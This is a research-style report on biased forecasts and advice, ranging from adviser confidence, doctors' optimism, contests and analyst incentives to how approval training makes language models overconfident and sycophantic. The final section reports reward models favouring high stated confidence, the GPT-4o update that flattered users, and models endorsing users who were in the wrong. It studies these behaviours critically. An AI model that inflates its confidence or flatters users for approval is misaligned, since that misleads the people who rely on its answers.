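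The second experiment, with 377 participants, varied how easy it was to check the adviser's accuracy. After each photograph, some participants learned how close the adviser had been, some never did, and others could give up one lottery ticket to find out. Participants could win at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows how far they moved from their own first guess towards the adviser's estimate, where 100% means adopting it.

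| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% (difference could be chance) |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

When information about the adviser's accuracy was free, participants were influenced mainly by whether the adviser had been right. When it was missing or cost money, they followed confident advisers more, whether or not those advisers were accurate. Confidence also discouraged people from checking. Of the participants who could buy the information, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one.

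These results help explain why Price and Stone's students did not punish overconfidence even though they saw the outcomes. Sah and colleagues' bad advisers were much easier to detect. A calibrated adviser who is 95% sure each time would be wrong five times in a row in only about one in 3 million sets of five, so people can see that something is wrong without using statistics. Price and Stone's overconfident adviser was right as often as the honest one and exaggerated by only 15 points. Sah and colleagues' participants also made their own guesses and could win money for accuracy, which gave them more reason to pay attention.

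Commercial overconfidence probably looks more like the kind Price and Stone studied. The Weather Channel's inflated 20% forecasts of rain were right in the sense that it usually stayed dry. Anyone could have checked them without paying, but doing so took more than a year of copying forecasts from a website. For most readers, that makes the forecasts' accuracy closer to information for sale than to free information.

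People can also misjudge advisers whose record they have seen for themselves. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes an experiment in which participants met the same advisers several times and still followed their advice more than its quality justified. Participants started with high expectations and then gave too much weight to evidence that confirmed those expectations.

### Famous forecasters

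Outside the laboratory, confident forecasters seem to attract larger audiences. In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) collected 1.6 million predictions from Twitter around the 2012 baseball playoffs. They measured confidence by the strength of the verb, so predicting that one team would "destroy" another counted as more confident than predicting that it would "beat" them. They estimated that, for professional pundits, constant confidence was associated with almost 17% more followers, and calling every game correctly with only 3.5% more. For amateurs, the figures were almost 20% and 7%. Amateurs have no television producer telling them to sound sure, so Smith and Wooten concluded that the demand for confidence comes from the public.

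That is reasonable, but the public may not be to blame for the small reward for accuracy. ESPN's account made only 27 predictions in the data, so its accuracy is mostly luck, and followers would be right to give it little weight. People may also follow an account because "destroy" is more fun to read than "beat", without believing its forecasts.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) examined forecasts that 284 political experts had made over about two decades. Those in more demand with the media tended to be more overconfident and less accurate than their obscure colleagues. The media may choose experts who make bold claims, as some banks hire optimistic analysts, or fame may make experts bolder. Either would produce the correlation even if every expert were sincere.

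### When an AI system states its confidence

People react to doubt from an AI system much as they do to doubt from a person. Kim and colleagues, in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers opened with doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less and agreed with it less often, but they answered more questions correctly. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

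Steyvers and colleagues, in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the probability the model assigned to its answer, people were better at telling which answers to trust.

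Expressing uncertainty therefore helped users but also made them trust the AI less, which its maker might count as a failure. Both experiments measured trust and reliance on questions that already had answers. Neither tested forecasts or which system people would pay for, so they don't show whether an AI forecaster that gives a 65% probability would lose customers to one that gives 80%.

### Hopeful patients and well-liked doctors

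A preference for good news is harder to study, because the people who receive it often differ from those who don't. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, studied 1,193 American patients who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had spread. Chemotherapy can prolong life in such cases, usually by weeks or months, and may relieve symptoms, but it does not cure the disease. Interviewers asked patients how likely a cure had seemed after they talked with their doctors. Only "not at all likely" counted as correct, and 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the colorectal cancer patients gave some other answer. Those answers included "a little likely" and "don't know", so not all of them showed a firm expectation of a cure.

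Patients also rated how well their doctors listened, explained things, gave information, encouraged questions and showed respect. Those who gave the highest ratings were the most likely to be mistaken.

| Rating of doctors' communication (out of 100) | Lung cancer patients mistaken about a cure | Colorectal cancer patients mistaken about a cure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 61% | 72% |
| 80–99 | 69% | 77% |
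| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After adjusting for other differences between patients, Weeks and colleagues found that the odds of a mistaken answer were 1.9 times as high with a perfect rating as with one below 80. Odds can make a difference sound larger than it is; the gap in the table is 13 percentage points for both cancers.

Nobody recorded what the doctors said, so we can't conclude that they earned good ratings by offering false hope. A naturally hopeful patient may both expect a cure and think well of the doctor. A patient who misunderstood an honest explanation may leave happier than one who understood it. Some patients may have known the truth but not wanted to say it to an interviewer. Even if some doctors did cause false hope, they may have been vague or too optimistic themselves, rather than giving a rosier prognosis than they believed.

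One result might hint that financial incentives contribute to these mistakes. Patients in integrated health networks, such as Kaiser Permanente and the Veterans Affairs hospitals, were less likely to be mistaken. These networks generally pay doctors a salary, while many other American doctors earn more when they give more treatment. However, the difference was no longer statistically significant when Weeks and colleagues stopped counting "don't know" and refusals as mistakes. The networks also differ from other providers in many ways besides pay.

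More recent research found a similar pattern. *Clinicians' and Advanced Cancer Patients' Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*, which followed 986 patients between 2020 and 2023, reports that 74% had an inaccurate idea of whether treatment could cure them. Patients with higher hopes for their survival and quality of life were more satisfied with their oncologists. This finding has the same weakness, since a patient's temperament may explain both the hope and the satisfaction.

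An experiment can avoid that problem by controlling what the doctor says. *Patient perception of physician compassion* (Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial that compared patients' reactions to a more optimistic and a less optimistic message. Patients preferred the doctors who gave the more optimistic message and thought them more compassionate. This is better evidence that hopeful messages win approval, much as visitors to the German weather service forgave a false alarm more readily than a spoiled outing. The trial doesn't show that doctors respond to this approval by misleading their patients, and an optimistic message may be honest.

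If doctors did respond that way, patients could be seriously harmed. Weeks and colleagues cite research in which patients with advanced cancer would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of a cure, but not for a substantially longer life without one. A patient who wrongly believes they have that chance may therefore choose treatment they would otherwise refuse. Doctors also may not need to mislead patients to be liked. Other research on advanced cancer found that patients whose doctors had discussed their prognosis had more realistic expectations, with no sign of greater distress or a worse relationship with the doctor.

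## When do competition and reputation correct a biased forecaster?

Competition and reputation correct a biased forecaster when customers want accuracy and soon find out who was right. When customers want reassurance, or can't check the forecasts, the same pressures may leave the bias in place or make it worse. A rival can win customers by giving them the number they like, and a forecaster who wants to look skilled may agree with what people already believe. In contests, entrants can often improve their odds of winning by exaggerating. The clearest evidence that competition helps comes from mergers between American stockbrokers. When these left fewer analysts covering a company, forecasts of its profits became more optimistic.

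### How much shading pays

Suppose a forecaster adds the same amount b to every probability it publishes. The lean brings in extra audience worth ab and costs kb² in lost trust. The cost grows with the square of the lean because readers hardly notice one or two points but can hardly miss thirty. The forecaster's gain is

ab − kb²,

which is largest when b = a/(2k). If a is 0.03 and k is 0.1, measured as shares of revenue, the most profitable lean is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. That is enough to turn a 5% chance of rain into 20%. It raises revenue by 0.45% through the larger audience and lowers it by 0.225% through lost trust, so a very small net gain can support a large lean. Doubling k halves the lean to 7.5 points.

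The same formula applies to a forecaster who is penalized for a poor Brier score, with the score in place of trust. Competition can increase or reduce the lean. A new rival raises k, because readers who dislike the lean can switch to it. If the rival leans too, it also raises a, because readers who like a lean can switch as well. If a and k both double, the lean stays at 15 points. Competition made advisers more overconfident in Radzevick and Moore's experiment, presumably because it raised a by a larger factor than k.

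### When readers allow for the lean

If readers work out that the forecaster adds 15 points, they can subtract them. When the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 35%, it publishes 50%, and readers take that to mean 35%. The forecaster then deceives nobody and gains no audience, but it still loses 0.225% of its revenue because its published record looks bad to anyone who scores it.

The forecaster would be better off if everyone agreed to stop leaning, but it would lose revenue by stopping alone. If it published an honest 35%, readers would still subtract 15 points and read it as 20%. It would lose 0.45% of its revenue through a smaller audience and save only 0.225% through greater trust. If readers expect a lean of e and the forecaster leans by b, it gains a(b − e) − kb². Its choice of b on a given day doesn't change e, so its best lean is still a/(2k), and readers are right to expect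 it.

Biased forecasts can still lose information. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a forecaster who adds 15 points publishes 100% for both an 85% chance and a 99% chance. Readers also need to know how large the bias is. Suppose half of all forecasters add 30 points, the other half add nothing, and readers can't tell them apart. If readers subtract the average of 15 points, every forecast ends up 15 points off, which adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score, the same as leaving a uniform 15-point bias uncorrected.

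Readers may also differ in how well they correct for bias. Large investors discounted stock analysts' recommendations while small investors took them literally, so small investors could lose money even when the bias didn't mislead large ones.

### Forecasters who want to look well informed

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that wanting to be known as accurate doesn't always lead a forecaster to try to be accurate. In its model, the forecaster and the market start with the same view, the forecaster also has private evidence, and neither knows how good the forecaster is. The market later judges the forecaster's talent by how close the private evidence seems to have been to the actual outcome.

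Suppose everyone starts out expecting growth of 2%, and a forecaster has equally reliable private evidence pointing to 4%. The forecaster's best estimate is then 3%. If the market assumes that forecasts are honest, it will infer from a forecast of 3% that the private evidence pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of about 3%, so evidence pointing to 4% will probably look too high once actual growth is known. The forecaster would rather the market believed the evidence pointed to 3%. An honest forecaster with that evidence would publish 2.5%, so this forecaster publishes 2.5% too, shading the forecast towards what everyone already expected.

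A market that understands this can't simply reverse the shading, because if it could work out the evidence exactly, the forecaster would again want to claim something more moderate. Only vaguer forecasts can be stable. In one stable outcome, the forecaster reports only "high" or "low". If the starting view and the evidence each have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the market reads these as 2.56% and 1.44%. Such forecasts are unbiased, but their expected squared error is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for honest forecasts and 1 for no forecast, so more than a third of the benefit of forecasting is lost.

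These results depend on forecasters not knowing their own ability. Those who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate their differences from the common view, because a well-informed forecaster's honest estimates differ more from it. The results also depend on how the market judges talent. If it commits in advance to judging forecasters only by the size of their published errors, they do best by publishing their honest estimates. A market that judges talent in a more sophisticated way can therefore get worse forecasts than one that follows this simple rule.

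A laboratory experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, supports part of this theory. People who wanted to seem well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. This makes sense, because they then had less of a common view to conform to.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) explains why firms that want to look competent may slant reports towards their customers' beliefs. Customers who can't check a report judge its source partly by whether the report fits what they already believe.

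In an invented example, customers think the economy has an 80% chance of growing. They believe that half of forecasters are experts who are always right, and that the other half have evidence that points the right way 85% of the time. One of the non-experts finds evidence of a recession. Combined with the shared initial 80% chance of growth, this evidence makes a recession 59% likely. The table shows how likely customers will then think it is that this forecaster is an expert, if they assume that all forecasters are honest.

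| | Forecaster predicts growth | Forecaster predicts a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Customers never learn the outcome | 53% | 41% |
| Customers learn the outcome (average) | 22% | 32% |

A forecaster whose customers never learn the outcome looks better by predicting growth, even when its own evidence points the other way. If all customers learn the outcome, a wrong forecast proves that the forecaster is not an expert, so it does better to report honestly. Honesty becomes the better strategy when the chance that customers will learn the outcome reaches about 57%. Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly concluded that firms slant less when customers get independent evidence of the truth. Competition between separately owned firms can help, because one firm's report can expose the slant in another's.

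### Customers who like to be right

Some customers want a forecast that agrees with them, whether or not the agreement helps them judge the forecaster. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) model newspapers whose readers dislike both slant and news that conflicts with their beliefs. If the two dislikes are equally strong, a newspaper does best by reporting halfway between the facts and its readers' beliefs. When the data show growth of 2% and every reader believes it is 4%, the newspaper reports 3%.

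In this model, adding a second newspaper doesn't change the published forecast. Both papers publish 3% and compete on price until neither makes a profit, so readers get the same slant for less money. If readers cared only about information, even a newspaper with no competitors would publish 2%.

Competition increases slant when readers disagree. Suppose their beliefs range evenly from 0% to 4%, while the data still show 2%. A single newspaper that wants to keep all of them reports 2%. Two newspapers report 0.5% and 3.5%, which is more slant than even their most extreme readers want. A reader who believes 4%, for example, would most like to see 3%. The newspapers move apart because two similar papers would have to undercut each other's prices, whereas readers with strong views will pay more for a paper that clearly favors their views. Someone who reads both can recover the facts, since each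 reports what the other leaves out, but most readers buy only one.

Mullainathan and Shleifer's model fits forecasts less well than news. A newspaper can slant a story by choosing which true facts to report, whereas a forecast can eventually be checked against what happened. Readers in the model also lose nothing by being misinformed, so it probably applies best to forecasts that people enjoy rather than use, such as a pundit's view of the next election. Learning the outcome quickly would do less to correct bias in these forecasts than in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, where customers want accuracy and slant works only because they can't observe how accurate a source is.

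### One prize for the closest forecast

Contests reward accuracy more directly, but a prize for the closest forecast can also reward exaggeration. Suppose ten forecasters honestly report a 60% chance of some event, and whoever comes closest wins a prize. An eleventh, who also believes 60%, has one chance in 11 of winning if they report it. If they report 90% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. They therefore have a reason to exaggerate, even though it worsens their expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.33.

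A report of 61% would win just as often and be almost as accurate. But a rival could then report 62%, and another could report 59%, below the group. In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that with many equally informed entrants, this competition ends with all of them reporting 0% or 100%, in proportions close to the true probabilities.

With eleven entrants, one stable outcome has seven reporting 100% and four reporting 0%. Each of the seven wins 8.6% of the time, and each of the four wins 10% of the time. Switching sides would lower an entrant's chance of winning, to 8% for one of the seven and 7.5% for one of the four. A moderate forecast never wins, because someone else is always exactly right. The average of the eleven forecasts is 64%, which is quite accurate, but the individual forecasts have an average expected Brier score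 of 0.47, and any entrant would get a better expected score by always saying 50%.

Real forecasters usually care about their own score as well as their rank, and they have different information from one another. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) found that such forecasters still typically have an incentive to exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. This makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, but someone who knows how they exaggerate can correct for it.

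Ottaviani and Sørensen got a similar result for forecasts of a quantity such as growth. In a large contest, the forecaster with a starting view of 2% and evidence of 4% publishes about 3.24% instead of the honest 3%. Moving away from the crowd slightly lowers the chance of being right, but the winner shares the prize with fewer people. The contest therefore pushes forecasts away from the common view, while the wish to look well informed can pull them towards it. Since forecasters may feel both pressures, *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines them with bias in a single model.

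Contest entrants do think this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Landgraf modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the entry with the best chance of a prize. This strategy distorts the forecasts and takes effort that could have gone into predicting basketball.

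Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that a forecaster who is far ahead can protect that lead by moving their forecasts towards those of weaker rivals. So the common defence of contests, that exaggeration stops helping forecasters once there are enough questions, doesn't always hold.

Suppose a contest has eleven questions. The leader correctly believes that each event has a 90% chance of happening, and the only rival says 50% every time. If the leader honestly reports 90%, the rival wins 1.9% of the time. If the leader reports 70% instead, the rival wins only 0.3% of the time, even though the leader's expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. A forecaster who is behind has reason to take long shots. But Monroe and colleagues found that two contestants will be roughly honest if both have a real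 chance of winning and each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

### Contests that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest can't make honesty the single best choice for every forecaster unless it picks the winner partly by chance. Their solution is a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on how its score compares with the others' average. In the example with eleven entrants, the eleventh has a 9.1% chance of the prize if it reports 60% and an 8.3% chance if it reports 90%.

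The disadvantage is that luck matters much more. Someone who knew the outcome in advance would have only an 11.3% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues therefore also propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. When the questions are independent and there are enough of them, this version almost always picks the best forecaster.

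In *WOMAC* (2025), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues say they knew of no meaningful competition that had used this lottery or a later one that makes forecasters approximately honest. They think one reason is that organisers don't want to choose winners at random. Theoretical work has continued, and *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) presents lotteries that keep forecasters honest in repeated contests, even if they plan ahead to later rounds.

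Srinivasan and colleagues tried to avoid lotteries by changing what forecasts are scored against. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening and it happens. Ordinary scoring gives a good forecaster who said 6% a very bad score. Their method instead compares the forecast with a combination of other forecasters' predictions, chosen for its accuracy on the other questions. If that combination comes to 4%, the forecaster who said 6% still does well. On real forecasting data, scores from this method predicted later performance better than ordinary scores did.

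However, they have not proved that their method keeps forecasters honest. One simple version uses the average of the most accurate forecasters, which would include any bias they shared. A forecaster who removed that bias could then score worse for doing so.

### Economists paid in publicity

Economic forecasters compete for attention even without a formal contest. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, assumed that employers pay economists partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity they attract when they are right. An economist who correctly predicts a recession that nobody else saw gets more attention than one of fifty who correctly predicted 2% growth. Economists with identical information therefore have a reason to publish different forecasts, like the contest entrants.

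They then examined twenty years of American growth forecasts from the Blue Chip survey. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual economist's, yet many economists regularly published forecasts far from it. The gaps were larger in industries where employers had more to gain from publicity, as the theory predicts. But as with optimistic stock analysts, employers may have hired people who sincerely held unusual views.

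Evidence from stock analysts is harder to explain by sincere belief. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, studied almost 1.4 million earnings forecasts from 1985 to 2001. If an analyst gives private information the right weight, a forecast above the consensus is equally likely to be too high or too low. Chen and Jiang found that analysts on average gave their private information too much weight, especially when it was favourable, but sometimes gave it too little when it was unfavourable.

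The size of these errors varied with what analysts stood to gain or lose. Analysts made smaller errors early in their careers, when a mistake does more damage to a reputation, and close to the earnings announcement, when people are more likely to remember the forecast. They leaned more towards good news if their employer later underwrote the company's shares. They overweighted private information more for heavily traded shares, which bring in more commissions, especially if they had good track records. A good reputation may therefore have helped them exaggerate, because clients had more reason to trade on their forecasts.

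Analysts who had been too optimistic in the past did not become less so later. Chen and Jiang conclude that either analysts don't learn from their mistakes or the optimism is mostly intentional. Their measures of incentives are indirect, but it is hard to see why an unconscious bias would shrink just when errors have worse consequences.

### What happened when brokers merged

Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, used mergers between brokers to test the effect of competition. When both brokers have an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm often needs only one, so the company loses an analyst for reasons that have little to do with its prospects. Comparing companies that have many analysts with companies that have few would be a poor test, because analysts choose which companies to cover.

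Hong and Kacperczyk compared companies that both merging brokers had covered with similar companies unaffected by the mergers. In the year after a merger, the first group had fewer analysts, and the remaining forecasts became more optimistic relative to those for the other companies. The effect was much stronger for companies that had few analysts before the merger, as one would expect if losing one of three independent analysts matters more than losing one of thirty.

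This is good evidence that competition reduced bias, though a merger can also change a firm's culture or remove the more pessimistic of two analysts. The result fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory better than Mullainathan and Shleifer's. Institutional investors have money at stake and can compare analysts, and companies report earnings every quarter, so one honest analyst can make the others' optimism obvious.

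### Impatient forecasters on Metaculus

A visible record and a proper scoring rule don't guarantee calibrated forecasts. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, scores its users' forecasts with a proper rule and awards reputation points when the outcome is known. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) point out that this timing gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate the probability of outcomes that could be settled early. For example, one question was whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. Forecasters could earn points for "yes" as soon as that happened, but had to wait until the deadline to earn them for "no". Those who prefer their points sooner therefore have an incentive to give "yes" too high a probability.

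If p is the believed chance of the event, q is the chance that it happens early, and forecasters value early points by a fraction r more than late ones, the report with the best expected Brier score is

(p + qr)/(1 + qr).

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance of happening early and a 10% chance of happening later, for a total of 30%. If they value early points 20% more than later ones, their best report is 32.7%.

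Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasts from 202 active users on 775 questions with a fixed date, such as who would win an election, and 798 questions that could end early only if the answer was "yes". When these users gave a 25% chance, the event happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions but only 17.1% of the time on questions that could end early. The gap remained when they compared forecasts by the same user and balanced the topics. Miscalibration added about 0.011 to the Brier score on questions that could end early, compared with 0.0023 on fixed-date ones.

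Impatience may not be the whole explanation, because people could also sincerely expect dramatic events to happen sooner than they do. Hoga and Lehmann reply that a thinking error should not depend on a question's wording, yet forecasts were too low instead of too high when questions asked whether something would *not* happen. But someone who sincerely overestimates the chance of war will also underestimate the chance of peace, so this test only rules out a general tendency to say "yes".

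The size of the gap is also a problem for their explanation. By the formula above, users would have to value early points at least 46% more than late ones to produce a gap this large. That is a strong preference for early points, given that half of the forecasts were for less than four months ahead. Sincere error probably accounts for some of the gap.

Selective attention to past forecasts can have the same effect as impatience. Hoga and Lehmann describe the "forecaster's dilemma", in which people look back at forecasts mainly after a disaster such as the 2008 financial crisis. A forecaster who always predicts disaster then looks skilled, because few people check the forecasts for years when nothing happened. To solve the timing problem, Hoga and Lehmann prefer to score every forecast on a date set in advance, whatever happens before then.

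### When correction is strong

The shading model suggests when competition and reputation will work well. The table changes one feature of the earlier example at a time.

| Situation | a | k | Most profitable lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.03 | 0.1 | 15 points |
| The loss of trust comes five years later, and the forecaster discounts it by 10% a year | 0.03 | 0.062 | 24 points |
| Only half as many people see the record | 0.03 | 0.05 | 30 points |
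| Customers lose money by error, so the lean attracts half as many and costs twice as much trust | 0.015 | 0.2 | 4 points |

Competition and reputation correct bias better when outcomes arrive quickly, because the forecaster is still in business and customers still remember the forecast. Analysts' errors are smaller just before earnings announcements, which is consistent with this. But The Weather Channel kept publishing inflated 20% chances of rain even though the outcomes were known within a day, so speed doesn't help much without a record of how past forecasts turned out.

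A forecaster's track record should include every forecast and show the size of the errors. A list of winners is easier to remember, but it rewards the exaggeration that wins contests. Leaderboards for AI forecasters may carry the same risk. A selective record is worse, because a forecaster can publish many bold predictions and advertise the few that came true.

Customers who lose money when forecasts are wrong, such as the institutional investors who restrain stock analysts, have a reason to check a forecaster's record and act on it. Most people reading a weather app have much less at stake, and a pundit's audience may have nothing at stake.

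Competition corrects bias only when the customer who chooses the forecaster is also the one harmed by its errors. Otherwise, more competition can make the chosen forecast worse. For example, a company selling bonds may ask several honest agencies for ratings and pay only for the highest.

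## Does training on human approval distort the probabilities AI models give?

Training on human approval can make a language model overstate its confidence and agree too readily with its users. Good evidence supports both effects, but less of it concerns forecasts of events. Current models move their probabilities towards a user's stated view or interest, mostly by modest amounts, but the studies that measured this didn't establish that approval training caused it.

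A weather service learns what its audience likes from complaints and viewing figures, but someone there has to decide to adjust the forecasts in response. AI developers can train a model directly on people's reactions, which can bias its forecasts toward what people like without anyone deciding to bias them.

### From paired answers to a trained model

A language model starts as a *base model*, which has learned to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers. *Preference training* comes after that, and typically has four steps:

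1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score that predicts what people will pick.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual formula for the third step. It amounts to assuming that if two answers have scores R₁ and R₂, people will prefer the first with probability

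1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

Suppose a user asks whether their start-up will get funding this year, and two equally well-written answers put the chance at 40% and 60%. Nobody knows the outcome yet, so the people choosing between them can't reward the more accurate one. If they pick the more hopeful answer in 60% of such pairs, the reward model will score it about 0.41 higher.

The fourth step can turn this mild preference into a strong one. Developers normally penalize the language model for moving far from its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, ideal training would multiply the odds of the hopeful answer by e^(0.41/β). Suppose the model began by giving each answer half the time. If β is 1, it would end up giving the hopeful answer 60% of the time, which matches the people's choices. If β is 0.1, it would give the hopeful answer 98% of the time, even though 40% of the choices favoured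 caution. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, but it moves the model in the same direction.

### GPT-4's lost calibration

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It compared the model before and after *post-training*, which included preference training, using multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the options closely matched how often they were right. Post-training "hurts calibration significantly", according to the report, although the two versions did equally well on average in a separate set of exams.

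This doesn't show that people had rewarded overconfidence, because even a perfectly accurate reward can have the same effect. Suppose the evidence makes option A 70% likely to be right and option B 30%. A calibrated base model puts 70% on A. If training then rewards correct answers, a model that picks A with probability q earns an average of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q),

which is largest when q = 1. The model learns to pick A every time, and the probability it assigns to A no longer measures how likely A is to be right.

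The damage may not extend to the forecasts that users see, because a model that picks A every time can still write that A has a 70% chance. Other researchers have found that these stated probabilities can be better calibrated than the hidden probabilities that a model assigns to its next word. A test of whether preference training affects forecasts therefore has to use the probabilities that models write.

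### Reward models and high confidence

Leng and colleagues studied stated confidence in two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B. They asked versions of each model from before and after preference training for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. The scores covered a broad range before preference training and were mostly near the top afterwards.

To find the cause, Leng and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers that people had compared. They attached a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When the two answers were identical apart from their scores, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the higher score, even if people had rejected that answer. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than without scores.

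The human choices used to train reward models rarely include explicit confidence scores, so the models' bias toward high confidence probably came from something else in the data. For example, good answers may tend to sound more confident than bad ones, in which case a reward model could learn to treat confidence as a sign of quality. A language model trained with that reward model can then earn more reward by always claiming high confidence, even if its answers are no better. Confidence stopped being a useful signal in much the same way when human advisers competed to sound more confident than each other.

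Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. They measured the result by *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by confidence. On a set of school maths problems, retraining cut this error by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary preference training.

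The second remedy changed the reward itself. If r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, m is the recent average score, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the new reward is

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. This method also improved calibration in tests, but it is not a proper scoring rule. Because the reward is linear in stated confidence, a model whose answer will probably beat the average does best by stating 100%, whatever the answer's real chance of being right. A penalty based on the Brier score would avoid this, but calculating it requires knowing which answers are correct.

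### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of approval training going wrong. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

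OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explained the cause in more detail. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

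The shading model in the previous section shows how this could happen. If a is the reward for each unit of lean, and k sets the penalty for leaning too far, the most rewarding lean is a/(2k). Suppose adding thumbs ratings to the mixture doubles a and, by diluting the old signal, reduces k by a quarter. The most rewarding lean then grows by a factor of 2.7, for example from 3 points to 8. This can happen without anyone intending it. A test that added the new signal without diluting the old one would show a smaller effect.

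OpenAI's tests failed to detect the problem partly because they measured approval too. Before a release, OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use the product. These users seemed to like the update. Results from automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

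Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release, even when user metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and explain even small updates publicly. It said it would change how it collected training feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and users can be satisfied for years with forecasts that nobody checks.

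*GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. He also found it interesting that this was the first time OpenAI had added such a reward. OpenAI's first explanation makes using thumbs ratings sound routine, so it isn't clear how new the practice was.

This is a stronger admission than Bruce Rose's remark about rain forecasts, because the company itself explained in writing which signals it had used. But OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings. It also did not connect the update with revenue. The episode shows that a developer trained a model partly on users' approval and then released it because users approved, but OpenAI did not report what happened to the model's probabilities.

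### People rate agreeable models more highly

The test users' reaction to GPT-4o was not unusual. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of them.

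They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. Participants whose behaviour was endorsed rated the quality of the replies 9% to 15% higher. Where Cheng and colleagues compared AI replies directly, participants also trusted the endorsing model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

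In the live conversations, the endorsement also made participants 25% more convinced that they were right in the conflict and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Many described the agreeable models as "objective" or "fair", so users may not recognise sycophancy.

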